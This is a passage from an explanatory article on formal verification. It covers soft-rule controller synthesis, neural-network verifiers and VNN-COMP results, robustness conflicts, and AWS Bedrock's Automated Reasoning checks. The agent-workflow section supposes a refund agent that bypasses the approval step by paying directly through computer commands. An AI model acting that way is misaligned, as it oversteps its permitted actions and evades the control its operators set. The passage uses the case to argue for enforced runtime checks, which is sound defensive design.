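- φ holds again and again (GF φ)
- none of these is guaranteed.

If arriving is a hard rule and never crossing the line is a soft one, a car that crosses once to pass the stalled vehicle reaches the second degree. A car that crosses a thousand times before stopping for good also reaches the second degree, so this measure is much coarser than the seconds or metres used in a rulebook.

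With n soft rules there are 4ⁿ combinations of degrees, or over a trillion for 20 rules. Dimitrova and colleagues avoid testing them one at a time.

1. Choose a maximum number of states, b, for the controller.
2. Create yes-or-no variables for the controller's possible moves and outputs. A solution to the MaxSAT problem then describes a complete controller.
3. Add counters, as hard conditions, to make sure the controller satisfies the hard rules. A counter limits how often a run can have visited a rejecting state of the automaton. It must rise with every such visit and may never fall, so a controller that could visit rejecting states forever has no valid counters.
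4. Add similar counters for each soft rule, and three soft conditions with weights 1 for G φ, n for FG φ and n² for GF φ.
5. Run the solver. If the result isn't good enough, increase b and repeat.

A controller that satisfies G φ also satisfies the two weaker conditions, so it earns all three weights. In an example from Dimitrova and colleagues, a restaurant robot should respond to a request from either of two tables at the next step but can't be at both tables at once. With n = 2, the weights are 1, 2 and 4. A robot that satisfies each rule again and again scores 4 + 4 = 8. A robot that always serves the first table and neglects the second scores 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, so the solver chooses the robot that shares its time. Dimitrova and colleagues note that reversing the priorities would favour perfect service at one table. The weights therefore affect how fairly the tables are served, so an engineer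 shouldn't simply accept the defaults.

The engineer can also tell from the result exactly which rules the controller weakens and how, because each combination of degrees corresponds to an LTL formula. Dimitrova and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method that adds up long-run averages for the rules, with which the engineer has to inspect the controller to find out how well it satisfies each rule.

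The encoding can still be large. It has a variable for each pair of controller states under each combination of inputs, so a controller with ten states and ten yes-or-no inputs needs 102,400 variables for its moves alone. Each further input doubles this number. MaxSAT is itself NP-hard, though modern solvers may be able to rule out most combinations without trying them.

In theory, step 5 eventually ends with an optimal controller, because Dimitrova and colleagues prove a limit on how many states one could need. If k is the largest number of subformulas in any relaxed version of the specification, the limit is

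((2^(k + log k))!)².

With the logarithm in base 2, this already exceeds 10¹⁷⁸ for k = 4. Engineers therefore stop when the result is good enough, the controller gets too big or time runs out. The controller they end up with is the best of its size, but a larger one might break fewer rules. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues include the method in their survey and note that the sizes of the actual automata may give a better limit.

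Much of this difficulty comes from having to account for the worst possible behavior of the system's surroundings. Dimitrova and colleagues note that when the surroundings are not treated as an opponent, methods for planning with ranked or weighted rules can reduce the problem to finding the best path through a graph. Reyes Castro and colleagues' planner for the blocked road works this way. It needs much less computation, but the plan may fail if the traffic does something unexpected.

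### The cost of each view

Where possible, the table gives the number of ordinary checks. An engineer who wants software to construct a controller from LTL rules has to check realizability under any of these views, so the other views don't always avoid the tests used to remove contradictions. But if the controller already exists, tolerating a conflict usually takes less computation than repairing the specification.

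| View | Task | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Remove contradictions | Test whether LTL requirements contradict each other | PSPACE-complete |
| Remove contradictions | Test whether a controller exists | Doubly exponential for LTL, polynomial in the number of states for GR(1) |
| Remove contradictions | Find one minimal core among n rules | Up to n of the tests above |
| Use many truth values | Check a model for ten parties who answer true or false | Ten ordinary checks |
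| Contain contradictions | Find which of Belnap's four values a formula has | Two ordinary checks |
| Rank the rules | Find the best achievable set of n strictly ranked rules | n realizability tests |
| Rank the rules | Find the best achievable set of n unranked or weighted rules | Up to 2ⁿ sets, or 4ⁿ combinations with the four degrees |
| Treat the specification as uncertain | Check a model with unknown facts | Two ordinary checks, or far more under the thorough semantics |
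| Treat the specification as uncertain | Check every reading when k independent questions are open | Up to 2ᵏ ordinary checks |

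## What can be encoded when the system is a neural network

Model checking starts from a finite list of states and transitions, and nobody can write a useful one for a neural network that steers a car from camera images. Engineers can instead encode small and medium-sized networks as constraints and give those constraints to a solver. For a language model, they currently have to check something else in place of the model.

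### From a network to constraints

Most networks that verifiers handle consist largely of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum a of its inputs, usually plus a constant, and outputs h = max(0, a). As a constraint, this is

(a ≥ 0 and h = a) or (a ≤ 0 and h = 0).

The weighted sums themselves are linear equations.

Suppose a toy network controls whether the driverless car pulls out from behind the stalled one. Its only input, g, is the distance in hundreds of metres to the nearest oncoming car. The driverless car pulls out if the network's output, p, is above 0.

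- h₁ = max(0, g − 0.4)
- h₂ = max(0, 0.3 − g)
- p = 2h₁ − h₂

The rule is that the car must not pull out when an oncoming car is within 50 metres. The engineer gives the solver these equations and the conditions for a violation, 0 ≤ g ≤ 0.5 and p > 0. If no values satisfy all of these constraints, the network obeys the rule. Each neuron is either on (a ≥ 0) or off, which gives four cases.

- Both on: g would have to be at least 0.4 and at most 0.3, which is impossible.
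- Only h₂ on: p = g − 0.3, which is never above 0 here.
- Both off: p = 0.
- Only h₁ on: p = 2g − 0.8, which is above 0 when g is above 0.4.

The last case gives a counterexample. At g = 0.45, the car pulls out with an oncoming car 45 metres away.

A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so verifiers avoid checking most of them by calculating bounds. For example, if the rule covered only distances up to 40 metres, g − 0.4 could never be positive, so h₁ would be 0 and p could not exceed 0. This bound holds in every case, so the verifier would not have to check them separately. When the bounds are too loose to give an answer, the verifier splits the problem by input range, or by whether a particular neuron is on, and calculates bounds for each part. This method is called branch and bound.

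As in model checking, contradictory conditions on the input, such as g ≤ 0.5 and g ≥ 1, let every network pass. Contradictory requirements on the output, such as p ≤ 0 and p ≥ 1, make every network fail. An engineer can detect contradictory input conditions by deleting the condition on the output and running the solver again. If it still finds no solution, the rule covers no inputs.

### NP-completeness

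Katz and colleagues, who developed the early verifier Reluplex, proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. One half of the proof shows that a correct guess about which neurons are on can be checked in polynomial time, because it leaves only linear constraints to solve.

The other half shows that a network can encode any 3-SAT problem. Solving such a problem means deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". Verifier developers now use this encoding to test their tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT problems with known answers. Each network has a single hidden layer of c + 2v neurons for a problem with v variables and c clauses. One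 construction of that size works as follows.

1. For each clause, one neuron computes max(0, 1 − t), where t counts the true parts of the clause. For the clause above, t = x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃. The neuron outputs 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails.
2. The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so y₁ ≥ 1 only if every clause holds.
3. The inputs may take any value from 0 to 1, so the network also has to expose fractions. For each variable, two neurons compute max(0, xᵢ) − max(0, 2xᵢ − 1), which is 0 when xᵢ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output, y₂, adds these up.

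An input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 is then exactly an assignment that satisfies all the clauses, and if no such input exists, the clauses contradict each other. A verifier that solved every such problem quickly would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known algorithm does. This is a worst case, and trained networks are often easier to verify.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 questions, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes many of the same benchmarks, four of which show the range.

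| Benchmark | Parameters | Property | Questions | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | about 4,000 | A sentence keeps its class throughout a region around it | 1,080 | 20 seconds |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | about 13,000 | Ten rules about which way to turn to avoid a collision | 186 | about 2 minutes |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | An image keeps its label if each pixel changes by at most 1/255 | 200 | 100 seconds |
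| VGGNet16 (images) | 138 million | An image keeps its label when some or all pixels change | 18 | 20 minutes on average |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 questions, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers created it in two months using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

These totals are weak evidence about large networks. Nearly a third of the questions come from safeNLP, whose networks are tiny, and a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple solved 46% of all the questions. The VGGNet16 network is large, but some of the properties checked on it allow only one pixel to change. The transformers have only two or three layers and are far smaller than large language models, which have billions of parameters.

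The best tool still can't answer some harder questions in the time allowed. Ladner and colleagues report a separate test in which α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, and it ran out of time on 5.0% of the questions. For one pair of networks, it proved that the smaller kept the correct label for 66.0% of the images and the wider for 60.3%. But it ran out of time on 14.3% of the questions about the wider network, so the wider one may be more robust.

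A "proved" verdict also depends on the verifier being correct. Anyone can rerun a counterexample, but the competition doesn't yet require verifiers to supply a proof that another program can check. The organisers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN.

Because of rounding, the same counterexample can violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. Earlier contests allowed a small tolerance, but Ladner and colleagues point out that two opposite verdicts could then both count as correct, if one tool proved the exact property and another found a counterexample to the slightly loosened one. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that needs the tolerance still earns points, but the organisers can't use it to penalise a tool that proved the property.

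### Rules about time, and degrees of violation

The toy network's property concerns a single decision, but R1 (never cross) and R2 (eventually arrive) concern a whole drive, so an engineer has to combine the network with a model of how the car moves. One benchmark does this for nine control tasks by building the motion and the controller into a single network, along with a safety certificate that defines a set of states. The verifier checks that no state in the set breaks the rule and that the system stays in the set after one step from any state in it. If both checks pass, a system that starts in the set obeys the rule forever. This method handles rules that must always hold, though the benchmark's systems are small, with states described by only two to six numbers.

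Engineers can also build violation measures into the network. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a network proposes settings for a power grid, and added layers calculate how far those settings violate limits such as a line's capacity. The verifier checks that the worst violation stays within a tolerance. An engineer could set a tolerance for each rule in a rulebook in the same way. This would limit the size of every violation, but it wouldn't show that the network broke the least important rule it could.

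Two parties who disagree about a rule can each check the same network against their own version. The methods for handling conflict therefore largely carry over to neural networks, provided someone can write the rules as numerical constraints.

### Examples that are too close together

Robustness properties can conflict with each other. Suppose two training examples, labelled "clear" and "blocked", lie 0.15 apart, and the specification requires the classifier to give every point within 0.1 of an example the same label as that example. The point halfway between them is 0.075 from both, so it must get both labels. A classifier gives each point only one label, so no classifier can satisfy the specification.

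Each requirement is easy to meet alone, but a verifier that checks them separately will find a counterexample to at least one. Retraining the network to fix that error will only move it to the other example, as with the car that either waits or crosses.

It is better to look for overlaps before training. Two regions of radius r overlap exactly when their centres are at most 2r apart, so the engineer only has to measure the distances between differently labelled examples. Checking pairs is enough, because if no two regions with different labels overlap, a classifier that gives every point the label of the nearest example meets all the requirements.

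Standard image datasets seem to be mostly free of this problem at the radii researchers use. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang and colleagues measured the distances between images in four of these datasets and found that differently labelled images were more than twice the usual radius apart. In the training set of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the closest such pair differs by about 0.21 in at least one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual radius is 8/255, or about 0.03.

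Ladner and colleagues' results offer some independent support. If one network provably keeps the correct label throughout two regions with different labels, the regions can't overlap. The CIFAR-10 test images around which a single network provably keeps the correct label therefore don't conflict with one another. They make up 66.0% of the test set at a radius of 2/255 and 35.5% at 8/255. The remaining images may also be free of conflicts, but these proofs don't cover them.

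Other kinds of data may be worse. If two patients have identical records and different diagnoses, their requirements conflict at every radius.

When regions overlap, the engineer can correct a wrong label or reduce the radius to below 0.075. The engineer can also let the classifier output "unsure". If "unsure" is acceptable everywhere, a classifier that always outputs it will pass, so the engineer might require the definite label within 0.04 of each example and accept "unsure" between 0.04 and 0.1.

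Some conflicts concern a whole population rather than individual inputs. Wing notes that several reasonable definitions of fairness are incompatible. If half of the applicants in one group would repay a loan but only a fifth in another would, a lender's model can't approve exactly the people who would repay and also approve both groups at the same rate. To check such rules, Wing proposes replacing the model of the environment with an explicit description of the data, including data the system hasn't yet received. The proof then depends on whether future applicants resemble that description.

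### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem (1953) states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. It may therefore seem that no verifier could handle an agent that writes and runs its own programs.

No checker can tell, for every controller, whether it ever crosses the line. For any program Q, we can write a controller that runs Q while the car stands still and then crosses. This controller crosses if and only if Q finishes, so a checker that worked for every controller could also tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

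The theorem rules out an algorithm that is right about every program, but it allows algorithms that handle a narrower class and checkers that sometimes answer "unknown". A finite transition system has a limited number of states to explore, and a ReLU network performs a fixed number of operations, so exact checks on both always finish, given enough time.

A language model with limits on the length of its input and output is also bounded, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule out verifying it. The number of possible inputs is a more serious obstacle, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens. Specification is another obstacle, because nobody has a formula for a helpful or honest answer. Wing points out that verification can only cover what people can formalize.

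### Checking an agent's workflow

The software around a language model is often much simpler than the model itself. Suppose an agent handles refunds, and each request moves from *requested* to *approved* to *paid*. An engineer can write this as a small transition system and check the rule "never pay before approval". The checker considers every move that the software permits, so a successful proof holds whatever the language model writes.

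"Never pay before approval" and "eventually pay every request" are unrealizable together if the manager may never approve. This is the same kind of conflict as in the car example, where the car may never get a gap in the traffic. Engineers can use any of the methods for transition systems here, with the same computational limits.

The proof doesn't cover anything the workflow model leaves out, such as whether the agent pays the right person the right amount. It also assumes the agent has no other way to pay. If the agent can run commands on a computer that reaches the payment system directly, it can skip the approval step, and the proof will still be valid for the workflow model. Seshia and colleagues recommend relying on assumptions that the system can monitor while it runs. Here, the payment system could refuse any payment that lacks an approval code and report the attempt.

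### Checking each answer against formal rules

The other substitute is to check a language model's answers one at a time. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers this as Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock, its service for building applications on language models, and describes the procedure in *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*.

1. A customer uploads a document, such as a staff handbook, and the service turns it into a "policy", a set of variables and formal rules.
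2. When a user asks a question, several language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and claims.
3. A solver compares these with the policy.

In AWS's example, the rule is that full-time employees with more than 12 months of service are eligible for parental leave. The service can return seven verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The premises and rules prove the claim | Full-time, 18 months: "You are eligible" |
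| INVALID | The claim contradicts the rules | Full-time, 18 months: "You are not eligible" |
| SATISFIABLE | The claim could be true or false | Full-time, length of service unknown: "You are eligible" |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises contradict each other or the rules, or the rules contradict each other | "I'm full-time and also part-time" |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The translations disagree too much | Two models read "how long I've worked here" differently |
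| TOO_COMPLEX | The input exceeds what the service can process | A rule that uses exponents |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | Some or all of the text matches no variable | A remark about the weather |

AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding*, a technical reference page, defines the verdict IMPOSSIBLE as the result when contradictions in the premises or policy rules prevent any valid conclusion. Suppose a policy for a driving-advice service contains "if the lane is blocked, the car may cross the line" and "if the line is solid, the car may not cross it". A driver stuck behind a stalled car beside a solid line asks whether to cross. Because a contradiction implies every statement (explosion), a service that looked only for a proof would approve either answer. The separate verdict prevents this and can identify the conflicting rules so that someone can repair them. But the conflict may stay hidden while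 drivers ask only about open roads, as it may in a test model that has no stalled cars.

When a translation is ambiguous, the service returns up to two interpretations, with scenarios that show how they differ. This resembles keeping several candidate specifications. The customer sets the share of translating models that must agree, but tests of translation by voting have found that models can make the same mistake.

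A VALID answer can still be wrong or harmful. AWS's example is "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which may pass if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. The solver also assumes the user's premises are true, so it can't detect an employee who lies about working full-time. The policy may also misstate the handbook. AWS scores how well the policy covers and matches the document, but these scores don't prove that the policy is faithful to it. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that documents with contradictory statements may not translate cleanly.

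The service returns its findings without blocking anything, and the customer's application controls what happens next. An application that shows the user every answer not marked INVALID would also show those marked TOO_COMPLEX, which nobody has checked. Even when the application handles every verdict sensibly, a check on one answer provides no guarantee about the next.

Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works relevant to formal methods for fact-checking and found the widest gap in verifying the checking systems themselves. In Amazon's service, the mathematical guarantee covers the solver but not the language models that translate the text. AWS advises customers who are sure of their rules to check the translation first when a result seems wrong.
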